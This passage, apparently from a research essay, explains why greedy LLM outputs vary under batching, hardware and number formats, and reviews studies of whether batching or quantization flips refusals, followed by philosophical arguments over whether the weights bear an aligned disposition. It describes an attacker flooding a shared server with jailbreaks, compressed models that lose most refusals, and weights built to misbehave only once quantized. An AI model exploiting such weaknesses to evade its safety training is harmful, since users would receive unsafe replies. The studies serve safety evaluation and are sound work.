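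Even identical reruns sometimes differ. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes an experiment on Nvidia's GH200 chip in which they matched exactly at only 30 percent of positions. The cause was one attention kernel in an Nvidia library, and turning it off made the reruns identical. Anyone measuring the effect of batch size should therefore first repeat the same calculation unchanged, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did.

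### A thousand greedy completions

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times with greedy decoding. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. The lab got 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". This split created only two groups, so most of the 80 versions came from later differences.

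The split of 992 to eight reflects how often the server's batches led to each order of addition, not the model's own probabilities. The model probably assigned the two continuations almost equal probabilities, since most changes happen at near-ties. Someone who treated the replies as random samples would wrongly conclude that the model gave "Queens" a much higher probability.

The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which give bit-identical results for a request regardless of how many others the server processes with it. All 1,000 replies were now the same. To measure the slowdown, the lab generated 1,000 short replies with a smaller model on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones, which fell to 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel.

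### How batch-invariant kernels fix the order

Batch-invariant kernels still divide the work among many cores, but they add the numbers for each token in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab changed normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which all involve long sums.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. The batch-invariant kernel computes the whole sum for one token on one core. If there are more tokens than cores, each core works through several tokens in turn, and the order within each sum stays the same. If there are fewer tokens than cores, some cores are idle. An ordinary kernel would split the sums to use those cores, but the batch-invariant kernel does not, so it runs more slowly.

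For matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the result into rectangular tiles and has one core compute all the sums in a tile. With small batches, ordinary software may split these sums or switch to a hardware instruction that can add in a different order. The batch-invariant version uses one configuration for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's version ran about 20 percent slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on a matrix shape from Llama 3.1 8B and found a peak speed 63 percent lower, so the slowdown depends heavily on the hardware and the shape.

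Keeping the order of addition fixed is harder in attention, which combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text. Its sums grow with the length of the text, so splitting them saves a lot of time even when the server has only one request. The server also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache, and it may process a long prompt in several chunks. The order of addition for the thousandth token has to be the same whether the first 999 are already in the cache or are processed with it.

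Thinking Machines Lab solved this in two steps. Its software first places the new tokens' results in the cache, so that the kernel always reads data in the same layout. The kernel then cuts the sum into pieces of a fixed size. An ordinary kernel that splits 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces would make each piece 250 tokens long, but it might use a different number of pieces under a different load. With a fixed size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always form three full pieces and one of 232.

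*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes another solution. One kernel computes the whole attention sum for a text in a single processing unit of the GPU, while another splits the sum across several units but adds in the same order. The software can use whichever is faster without changing the result. According to the report, this makes the overhead of batch-invariant attention negligible. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, so the method is practical for a major model.

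### Hardware, number formats and long reasoning

The batch is only one part of the serving stack that affects rounding. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights under greedy decoding in 12 setups, which combined two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated this in BF16, in the more precise 16-bit format FP16, and in FP32. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 setups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems:

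| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Reply length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

With a standard deviation of 9 points, the best and worst setups differed by more than 9 points. But each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9 points is only about three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Gains and losses on individual problems cancel out more fully in a large test.

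Long reasoning amplifies small differences partly because every token is another chance for a change. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often batching changes the top token before two versions of a reply have diverged. They call this a token flip, which is different from a flip in the label of a whole reply. Across five models and three sets of problems, token flips occurred at 0.3 to 1.3 percent of steps. If the rate is 0.5 percent and steps are independent, a 100-token reply has about a 39 percent chance of at least one token flip ($1-0.995^{100}$), and a 1,000-token reply has more than a 99 percent chance.

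Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning models also have many near-ties between their top two tokens. An early change can then lead the model to solve the problem by a different method, with different mistakes and a different length. For the DeepSeek model based on Qwen, the 12 BF16 replies to an AIME'24 problem first differed after about 46 tokens on average. In FP16 this happened after about 430 tokens, and in FP32 the replies never differed. Some of the contrast in reply length between reasoning and ordinary models comes from the test's token limits, which were 32,768 for reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

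Accuracy averaged over many sampled replies varied much less across setups than the accuracy of a single greedy run. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and ran each AIME'24 problem 64 times, the DeepSeek-Qwen model's average accuracy had a standard deviation across six setups of 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 points in FP32. Random draws alone could produce differences of this size, so there is little sign that the setup changed the model's average accuracy.

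When greedy decoding produces different text for the same prompt, the final answer is often still the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two larger models on a server at three levels of load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. For Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Each model's accuracy stayed within about 0.3 points. Both models solved about 94 percent of these problems, so the results may not extend to problems on which a model is less certain, or to decisions about whether to refuse.

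### How far the logits move

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the shifts in the logits directly. They ran fixed texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, both alone and in batches of 32, and compared the next-token logits at each position. In FP16, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19 percent. All 62 were among the 1,405 positions with a logit gap below 0.05, so the top token changed at about 4.4 percent of those.

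They compared number formats on one type of GPU and counted 320 token flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The smallest shift they observed in the gap was 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32. These ratios are $2^3$ and $2^{13}$, as expected when the formats store 7, 10 and 23 binary digits respectively after the leading 1.

The paper's description of this as exact scaling with precision fits only part of the data. The smallest possible shift follows from the definition of each format, so the match mainly confirms that the measurements are sound. Typical shifts were also about 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, but only about 870 times larger in FP16 than in FP32, because FP32 divides numbers so finely that accumulated errors cover many steps. FP32 is still far more stable, but the full factor of 8,192 would exaggerate the improvement.

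Batch invariance can also appear by accident. For an instruction-trained version of the same small model in BF16, batching changed the logit gap at about 54 percent of steps with 384-token texts and a batch size of 8 or 16. It changed nothing at 384 tokens with a batch size of 32, or at 512 tokens with any of the three batch sizes. A tester who used only 512-token texts would conclude that the system was batch-invariant. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty argue that a published rate of token flips means little without the text length and batch size.

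### Training a model to have wider gaps

If token flips happen at small gaps, training might prevent some of them by widening the gaps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\text{loss}=\text{ordinary loss}+\max(0,\;m-g)$$

where $g$ is the logit gap at a step and $m$ is a target. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches the target. They set $m$ to twice the 99.9th percentile of the shifts they had measured, following the same reasoning as the $2\varepsilon$ limit. For the model in their main test, this gave a target of 1.5.

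They fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems with and without the penalty. They then compared its greedy replies to 256 test questions when each question ran alone and in a batch of 32. The penalty reduced the share of replies that differed from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, and the number of token flips from 197 to 128. It also lowered accuracy on the full test from 35.9 to 33.1 percent.

The penalty did not improve the worst case. The largest gap at which a token flipped was 0.5 without the penalty and 0.625 with it. The penalty discourages small gaps but can't rule them out, and training doesn't change how the hardware rounds. The benefit was also limited to the kind of text used in training. On programming problems, slightly more replies differed than before. The researchers trained only models with about half a billion weights or fewer, so the effect on larger models is unknown.

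For a given prompt, the weights largely determine how many steps have a small gap between the top two tokens' scores, and so how sensitive the reply is to rounding. The serving stack determines which token scores highest at those steps.

### Recomputing only some steps

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, including those from users who don't need repeatable replies. Gond and colleagues measured this with SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. SGLang produced 931 tokens per second when handling 11 ordinary requests at once. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

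The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the ordinary kernels, then checks them by recomputing a window of recent tokens in a batch of fixed shape, so the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. It sends tokens to the user only after checking them. Checking is relatively efficient because the GPU can process many known tokens at once, and more than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that don't need a deterministic reply skip the check.

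Chu and colleagues reduce the checking further with MarginGate, a system that recomputes a step only when the logit gap is below a threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B in batches of eight, it recomputed 18.56 percent of steps, and every test reply matched the reference. This added 29 percent to the running time, compared with 64.6 percent for LLM-42. For a DeepSeek reasoning model, MarginGate recomputed 49.5 percent of steps and added 84.5 percent to the running time, more than LLM-42's 72 percent. Part of the added time comes from the prototype, which has to restart generation after each correction.

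The thresholds were surprisingly high, at 4 for Llama and 16 for the reasoning model, although the token flips in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's FP16 test all occurred at gaps below 0.05. With a threshold of 2, about 1.7 percent of Llama's replies still differed from the reference, so some tokens must have changed at gaps above 2. In about 10 percent of the reasoning model's token flips, the replacement came from outside the top 50 tokens. Near-ties explain most token flips, but larger shifts sometimes occur. Chu and colleagues chose each threshold because it worked on a set of test problems, so it can't guarantee identical replies to new prompts.

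Other methods keep the ordinary kernels but control how the server uses them. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a fixed shape so that the kernels always compute in the same order, and reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant inference. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the batch often affects the result only because the software chooses between kernels based on it. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that control this choice. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, while the deterministic modes built into existing software took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. If these results hold up in wider use, the loss of speed will no longer be a strong reason to accept varying replies.

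### What current software guarantees

SGLang and vLLM, another popular open-source program, both offer a deterministic mode that is off by default. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta feature. It works on recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the developers have verified it on models including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama.

According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, its deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero. The user supplies a seed with each request, and the same seed gives the same reply. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers replaced the usual function for random draws because it is sensitive to batching. The new function adds noise calculated from the seed to the logits. In 50 trials per test with Qwen3-8B, ordinary SGLang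 gave up to 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always gave one. The average slowdown was about 34 percent.

Independent tests found gaps in both modes. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if the same prompt and sampling state always produce bit-identical logits, no matter how the server schedules the work. They varied the batch, how the server split a prompt into chunks, and whether it used cached results. They also compared generating a reply token by token with processing the same text all at once.

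With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. SGLang's passed with one attention kernel, but with another, only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating and processing matched. With Gemma 3 4B, both failed some comparisons in every type of test. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of verified models, so vLLM's failure doesn't contradict its documentation. The test is stricter than most users need, because logits can differ in their last bits without changing any token. Qin and colleagues built an engine, also called Vosti, that passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also proved that its scheduling and main calculations meet their definition under stated assumptions.

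Even a working deterministic mode covers only one setup. Xin and colleagues write a reply as

$$y=F(x,s;\,M,D,T;\,B)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the seed, $M$ the model, $D$ the hardware and software, $T$ the values their system fixes in advance, and $B$ the state of the batch. Batch invariance means that changing $B$ alone never changes $y$. A different GPU, software version or number of GPUs changes $D$ and can still produce a different reply. Some 8-bit formats create another problem, because they calculate one scaling factor from the whole batch, so numbers from other users' requests can affect the rounding.

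In exact arithmetic, the output distribution $P_{\theta,\lambda}(y\mid x)$ used earlier depends only on the weights, the decoding settings and the prompt. In floating-point arithmetic, it also depends on $D$, $T$ and $B$. This dependence usually changes the probabilities of sampled replies very little, but under greedy decoding it can determine the whole reply when the top tokens are nearly tied. A batch-invariant server would give the same version of the Feynman reply every time, but another batch-invariant server with different hardware could consistently give a different version.

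## Whether numerical variation changes safety behaviour

If server load could change whether a model refuses a harmful request, that would matter much more than whether a reply about Feynman says "Queens" or "New York City". *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four studies that tested this possibility. All four used greedy decoding, so random draws could not explain any differences between replies.

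### A first signal, mostly scoring errors

The first study gave three small models, with about 1 to 3 billion weights, the same questions alone and in batches of up to 32. Some questions tested safety, including harmful requests and questions that invite a biased answer, while others tested capability, meaning knowledge and reasoning, as a control. Replies were scored automatically, and 0.51 percent of safety labels changed, compared with 0.14 percent of capability labels. The two rates should be about equal if batching simply made all replies less stable.

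Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), from the same research project, describes a repeat with 187 questions per model, chosen to include some near the boundary between two labels. The rates rose to 1.68 and 0.42 percent. Between 7 and 11 percent of the replies changed in some way, so most changes did not affect the label. Labels flipped most often on questions about truthfulness and bias, and never on a standard set of plainly harmful requests.

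Differences in reply length and scoring may explain the gap between safety and capability more simply than fragile safety training does. Safety replies took roughly three to five times as long to generate, which suggests that they were longer and gave rounding more chances to change a token. The scoring software only had to find the letter of a multiple-choice answer for capability questions, but for refusals it had to recognise wording that can vary a great deal.

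The refusal-detection software at first missed refusals such as "I can't" when the model used a curly apostrophe. Fixing this removed five of 49 apparent safety flips. Of the remaining 44 flips, 26 made the reply less safe and 18 made it safer, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.29).

A reviewer then read 63 candidate flips and judged that the model's behaviour had really changed in only 17 (27 percent). Many of the others were refusals in different words. Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) multiplies the automatic flip rate, rounded up to 0.6 percent, by 27 percent for a corrected rate of about 0.16 percent. The unrounded rate of 0.51 percent would give 0.14 percent. With a sample of only 63, the rate could plausibly lie between about 0.11 and 0.23 percent, even if the reviewer made no mistakes. Only one person did the review, and it couldn't find real changes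 that the software had missed.

Larsen's flip rates of 5 to 12 percent at temperature 0 were far higher, but some of those flips came from his judge's inconsistency and others were changes between refusals and partial answers.

### Fifteen models without a common pattern

The second study extended the batch test to 15 models. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 141* (2026) gives the results for the first seven models and for eight added later:

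| Models | Safety labels changed | Capability labels changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven | 0.63% | 0.47% | 1.36 |
| Next eight | 0.85% | 1.09% | 0.78 |
| All fifteen | 0.75% | 0.80% | 0.94 |

The first seven models alone would have supported the original finding, but the next eight reversed it. Across all 15, there is no sign that batching generally affects safety more than capability. The main direction of the flips also changed, with 159 going from compliance to refusal and 81 going the other way. These labels were scored automatically and not checked by hand. If 73 percent of the flips were errors here as well, the real rate of safety flips would be about 0.2 percent.

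The rate of safety flips varied widely between models, from zero for TinyLlama to 2.39 percent for Phi-2. The type of alignment training did not explain the differences. Results from the first seven models had suggested an effect (p = 0.008), but three of the four types had only one model each. With at least three models of each type, the effect disappeared (p = 0.942). How often a model normally refused was also almost uncorrelated with its flip rate (r = 0.028).

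The best predictor of the safety flip rate was output instability, the share of replies whose text changed at all under batching. The correlation between the two was 0.909 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.97). Part of this correlation is built in, because the scoring software always gives identical text the same label, so a label can change only if the text does. The correlation would be perfect if the same share of text changes also changed the safety label in every model. The result therefore shows that this share is fairly similar across models. This means an operator can screen a model by comparing texts automatically, and run a full safety test only if many of them change. Banterhearts estimates that a model whose text changes on 15 percent of questions will have a safety flip rate of about 1 percent.

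### Other people's requests in the batch

An attacker might flood a shared server with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) to try to make the model's replies to other users less safe. The third study tested this on the original three models. It ran each safety question both alone and alongside seven other requests, which were harmless questions, jailbreaks, a mix of both, or requests that the model refuses.

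In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 143* (2026), refusal rates for questions batched with other requests stayed within 1.06 percentage points of the rate for questions run alone. This rules out only a large effect, because the study could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 points or more. The study could also confirm that a question had shared a batch with the intended requests in only 22.1 percent of the cases it checked. If all the other questions had run alone, a true effect of 4 points would have appeared as a difference of only about 0.9 points.

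A few replies did flip, 31 in total across the conditions with harmless, jailbreak or mixed neighbours, and 28 of those flips were towards the unsafe side. This is weaker evidence of a real lean than Kadadekar's 95 percent confidence interval for the unsafe share (75 to 97 percent) implies, because the interval wrongly treats the 31 flips as independent. Comparisons between conditions in the technical report imply that the flips came from only 15 to 19 different model-question pairs. Each pair also had the same baseline in all three conditions, a single reply generated without neighbours. If that reply narrowly came out as a refusal, the same question could produce an unsafe flip three times.

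The three kinds of neighbouring request had similar effects, so their content probably made no difference. Banterhearts suggests that the flips leaned towards compliance because these models had more narrow refusals than narrow compliances. If so, the direction depends on which questions a test includes, which could explain why the 15-model study found the opposite lean.

### The same questions with batch-invariant kernels

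None of this had shown directly that rounding caused the flips. For the fourth study, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first study, using an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. Kadadekar ran each question alone and in a batch, first with vLLM's ordinary kernels and then with its batch-invariant mode, which, according to vLLM, an operator can turn on with a single setting.

| Kernels | Cases | Changed text | Changed label |
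|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55 | 25 | 22 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

Batch-invariant kernels are designed to give identical text, so the second row mostly confirms that they worked. The comparison is still the best evidence on the cause, because both runs used the same models, questions and batches. The 22 flips must therefore have come from how the ordinary kernels handled the batch. The 40 percent flip rate doesn't measure how common flips are, because Kadadekar chose cases that had already flipped once.

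Of the 22 flips reported in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026), ten were on questions about bias, eight on questions about truthfulness and only four on jailbreaks. The study is therefore stronger evidence about safety labels in general than about refusals.

The other 33 cases did not flip on the H100 even with ordinary kernels. The first study had used a laptop GPU, so for some questions, being close enough to flip apparently depends on the machine. The direction of the flips also differed between the two. In the first study, batching made 13 of these 22 replies less safe and nine safer, while on the H100 it made eight less safe and 14 safer.

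### What 0.16 percent means for a million requests

At a rate of 0.16 percent, batching would change the model's behaviour on about 1,600 of every million borderline requests sent to a server that uses greedy decoding, compared with processing each request alone. This estimate assumes that the requests resemble Kadadekar's test questions, that the reviewer's 27 percent is right, and that the model and server respond to batching as the tested ones did.

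The first assumption is doubtful because most of the test questions were not borderline. For the questions chosen near the boundary, the automatically measured flip rate was 1.68 percent. If 27 percent of those flips were real, the true rate would be about 0.45 percent, or 4,500 requests in a million.

These figures don't measure the increase in harmful replies, because flips go both ways. If 1,600 flips split as the 44 in the first study did, about 945 replies would become unsafe and 655 would become safe, a net increase of about 290 unsafe replies. If they split as in the 15-model study, 540 would become unsafe and 1,060 would become safe, a net decrease of 520. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether batching would make the service slightly more or less safe overall.

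Banterhearts gives a much higher estimate of about 24,000 additional unsafe replies per million, based on the third study. That figure comes from dividing 11 unsafe flips by 468, the number of questions given to each model, but the flips came from three models. Dividing by all 1,404 question-and-model pairs gives about 7,800 per million, before any correction for scoring errors.

The flips would also be spread very unevenly across requests. A million copies of one near-tie request could produce hundreds of thousands of flips if the server's batches regularly switched between two orders of addition, while the same number of copies of a request that the model firmly refuses would probably produce none.

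For comparison, the company's model in the earlier example would give 20,000 harmful replies per million requests at temperature 1. Kadadekar's results don't cover sampling, very large models or servers that spread one model over several GPUs. But when a service samples at an ordinary temperature, random draws probably affect its refusals much more than batching does.

### Whether a compressed model is a new model

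Quantization, or compressing the weights, is harder to classify because it changes the function the model computes but can look to an operator like part of the configuration. Some software compresses the original weights as it loads them, and the model usually keeps its name. The change affects every prompt and is the same every time, whatever else the server is doing. A test result for the original weights may not hold for the compressed ones.

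People often treat a compressed model as the same model because its answers are about as good as before. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether compressed models that still answer well also stay as safe. The study covered 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights, GGUF formats down to about 2 bits per weight, and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. It assessed quality with three measures, based on comparing answers with reference texts or rating their coherence, and tested safety on refusals, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

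Kadadekar first checked whether quality and safety rose and fell together as a model was compressed further. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This is not very surprising, because the correlations for six models would have mixed signs about 97 percent of the time even if quality and safety were unrelated. The finding is still a good reason not to use quality as a substitute for a safety test, because a substitute would need a consistent relationship with safety.

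Individual cases give a clearer warning. Kadadekar calls a version a "hidden danger" if its quality score drops by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate drops by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition, including seven of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ. Their refusal rates fell by between 12 and 68 points. The table shows some of them, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference text:

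| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.39 | −12.27 |

The size of the changes depends on the scoring. When a judge model labelled the replies, the largest change for any GPTQ version was 51 points, not 68. But a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9 percent, and its labels did not move any version out of the hidden-danger group. No GGUF version with 4 or more bits was in that group, and Prasad and Pal found little general harm at 4 bits. The compression method therefore seems to matter as well as the number of bits.

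Kadadekar measured the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing, but this did not identify the dangerous versions. In every compressed model tested, the direction stayed almost the same as in the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 means identical), even where most refusals had disappeared. The wording of the refusals was more informative, because models that lost many refusals also tended to open the remaining ones in more varied ways. A score based on this kind of drift flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss. Kadadekar set its thresholds on the same data, though, so it may work less well on other models.

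For safety testing, it makes sense to treat a quantized model as new weights rather than as a detail of how the model runs, because quantization can remove most of a model's refusals. Another reason is that people can deliberately build weights that behave well until someone quantizes them.

### A near-tie shows near-indifference

Batching has much smaller effects than quantization, because it can usually change a greedy reply only where two tokens are almost tied. Banterhearts illustrates this with an invented case in which the first token of a refusal has a logit of 3.21 and the first token of a compliant answer has 3.18. In a batch, these become 3.19 and 3.20, so under greedy decoding the model goes from always refusing to always complying.

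If refusing and complying are the only two options, the probability of compliance at temperature 1 rises from 49.3 to 50.2 percent. The two were almost equally likely before the change and still are. A single refusal under greedy decoding doesn't show this, because the output looks the same whether the refusal token had a probability of 51 percent or 99.9 percent. So even when the batch that caused a flip is of no interest, the flip shows that the refusal was never firm and that ordinary sampling would probably often produce compliance instead.

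A near-tie between two tokens does not always mean that the model is about as likely to comply as to refuse. Suppose two openings each have a probability of 30 percent, one leading to a refusal and the other to compliance, and other refusals share the remaining 40 percent. Rounding could then flip the greedy reply, although the model refuses 70 percent of the time when sampled. A near-tie late in a reply is also little evidence of how likely the model was to get that far. Chu and colleagues found that a few token flips happen even when the gap between the tokens is large, so a flip is strong evidence of a near-tie but not proof.

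The server and the model explain different things about a flip. A particular user got compliance instead of a refusal because of the server, since the same weights and prompt gave stable replies once Kadadekar switched to batch-invariant kernels. But the vast majority of requests could not flip, and this one could because its prompt and the model's weights produced a near-tie that would exist in exact arithmetic too.

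Banterhearts concludes that a safety evaluation should treat the model, the scheduler and the kernels as one unit. That is right for predicting the exact text a user will receive under greedy decoding, but less convincing for measuring how strongly a model tends to refuse, since switching kernels barely changes the probabilities.

Batch-invariant kernels make a single server resolve each near-tie the same way every time, but the near-ties remain, and the consistent choice may be the unsafe one. In the fourth study's batch-invariant run, 19 of the 55 replies got the lowest possible score both alone and in a batch. Some of these were wrong answers to knowledge questions, but a consistently low score can also mean that the model consistently fails to refuse.

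## Arguments over what bears the disposition

Tracing a flip partly to the server and partly to the weights doesn't settle what has the disposition to comply. Philosophers have argued over similar questions about glasses, poisons and dice, and their arguments help test the three definitions of what is aligned.

### The case for the weights

The argument that the disposition belongs to the weights has three premises:

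- Alignment training changes the weights and leaves the decoding procedure alone.
- The weights stay the same from one request to the next and from one machine to another.
- With exact arithmetic, the weights fix the output distribution for every prompt under every decoding configuration.

Lewis supports this argument with the general principle that dispositions are intrinsic, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He imagines a sorcerer who would cast a spell to stop a particular glass from breaking if anything struck it. An identical glass with no sorcerer would break if struck. Lewis concludes that both glasses are fragile, and that the protection comes from a disposition of the sorcerer. By the same reasoning, two people who download identical weights have models with the same dispositions, even if one of them uses greedy decoding and never sees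 a harmful reply.

The premise that the weights fix behaviour under every setting gives no reason by itself to treat the weights as the bearer of the disposition, because a decoding configuration also fixes the output distribution for every possible set of weights. The premise about training does give a reason. A temperature of 0.7 contains no information about explosives or refusals, and it divides the logits in the same way whether the user wants a recipe or a weapon, so whatever makes the model treat the two requests differently is in the weights.

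The main objection uses a sampler that always picks the least likely token. In the earlier two-token example, "Sorry" has a logit 4 higher than "Sure", so this sampler would make the model comply every time, and it would make a model trained to comply refuse every time. With a full vocabulary, it would mostly produce gibberish. No weights would therefore count as aligned if they had to produce good behavior under every setting.

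This sampler is closely related to ordinary decoding. A negative temperature reverses the order of the logits, and as $T$ approaches zero from below, the usual formula puts all the probability on the least likely token. At $T=-1$, the two-token model complies 98.2 percent of the time. Anyone who wants to exclude the sampler therefore needs a reason to accept positive temperatures and reject negative ones.

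Those who think the weights bear the disposition can reply that we judge dispositions in normal conditions. Lewis describes a man who hates styrofoam so much that he tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck. The dish would break if struck, but calling it fragile would be misleading at best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of interference a mimicker, because it imitates a disposition that the object lacks. The sampler that picks the least likely token seems to mimic misalignment in the same way.

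Lewis points out that some dispositions work indirectly. HIV kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections, and we still call it a lethal virus. So the dish could be fragile even though it breaks indirectly. Weights always produce text indirectly, through some sampler, so anyone who rules out a disposition because it works indirectly has to explain which samplers are normal.

### Can "normal settings" be defined without circularity?

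Philosophers generally agree that a definition of fragility needs a clause about standard conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that the clause makes the definition empty, because it then means that a fragile thing would break if struck unless it didn't. Lewis reports a related warning from the philosopher C. B. Martin that anyone who adds "other things being equal" must eventually list those things, and that the list will include the dispositions of the glass, which makes the definition circular. Lewis avoids this by holding fixed an intrinsic property that would help to cause the breaking, such as the structure of the glass, which can be described without mentioning fragility.

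Defining a language model's normal settings as those under which aligned models behave well would be circular. A harmful reply at temperature 2 could then never be evidence against the weights, because it would only show that temperature 2 isn't normal. A useful definition has to specify normal settings without mentioning safety.

One option is to use the settings under which the model was trained, often temperature 1 with no truncation. This avoids circularity but is very narrow, because it would exclude even the settings that some developers recommend for their own models.

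Another option is to use whatever settings are common in practice. But a change in common practice could then make the same weights aligned one year and misaligned the next. The encyclopedia's discussion of poison suggests a reply. "Poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, but in another conversation it may mean poisonous to dogs, though arsenic itself is the same in both. "Aligned" could likewise be short for "aligned at the settings people now use". A change in common settings would then change the word's meaning without changing the weights.

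A more demanding definition counts settings as normal if the model writes coherently and answers harmless questions about as well as usual. Testers can check this without sending any harmful requests. The definition rules out the sampler that picks the least likely token, but it allows one that decodes normally until someone mentions explosives and then copies out a manual regardless of the logits.

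A further condition excludes that sampler too. The decoding rule may use only the scores, and it may never make a lower-scoring token more likely than a higher-scoring one. Positive temperatures, top-k, top-p and min-p meet this condition, but negative temperatures don't. The reason is that training raises the scores of some tokens relative to others, so a rule that reverses the order discards what training did. This reasoning doesn't assume that the weights are safe, since it would also apply to a model trained to be harmful.

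The condition excludes refusal-gated decoding and penalties for repeated tokens, which are common, because both treat a token differently depending on which token it is. Excluding the gate seems right if the question is about the weights, since the gate's protection isn't in them. Excluding the penalties is harder to justify, so the boundary is partly a matter of choice, though it isn't circular.

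Even with these restrictions, temperature 2 counts as a normal condition for any model that still writes coherent text at that temperature. The appeal to normal conditions gives a reason to disregard what the weights produce under the least-likely-token sampler, but not to disregard a model's 12 percent compliance rate at temperature 2.

### Answers that stay the same across settings

If an effect of training persisted under many settings, that would be evidence that it lies in the weights. *The Alignment Tax*, dated March 2026, makes this argument about homogenised answers, meaning that all ten sampled answers to a question have the same meaning. The comparison of decoding settings described earlier didn't go above temperature 1, but another test in the paper did. The share of questions with homogenised answers was 62 percent at temperature 0.3, 40 percent at 1 and 38 percent at 1.5.

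Changing the weights had a much larger effect than raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5. For Qwen3-14B, the rate was 1.0 percent in the base model and 28.5 percent in the aligned version. In one model that the paper followed through training, the rate rose from zero in the base model to 1.5 percent after training on example replies, and to 4.0 percent after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. A model from another family, trained with a different recipe, reached only 0.5 percent.

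These results support the view that the weights bear the disposition, but the paper overstates the case in claiming that homogenisation is a property of the learned distribution and not of the sampling procedure. The rate fell by more than a third between temperatures 0.3 and 1. Under greedy decoding, any model, even a base model with no alignment training, would give ten identical answers apart from rounding effects. The weights determine how slowly the answers spread out as the temperature rises, but any single rate also depends on the sampling settings.

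The finding may not apply to refusals either. The questions tested factual knowledge, and in the refusal experiments described earlier, decisions became less stable at higher temperatures. The size of the effect also depends on the method for judging whether two answers mean the same thing. Grouping answers by shared pairs of words gave the 40 percent figure, while comparing numerical representations of their meaning gave 79 percent.

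In the model followed through training, the average uncertainty about the next token fell by only about a third, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats (a unit of entropy). The wording could still vary while the meaning stayed the same. A model could also refuse in many ways at a high temperature, so varied text alone doesn't mean that its decision is unstable.

### A loaded die

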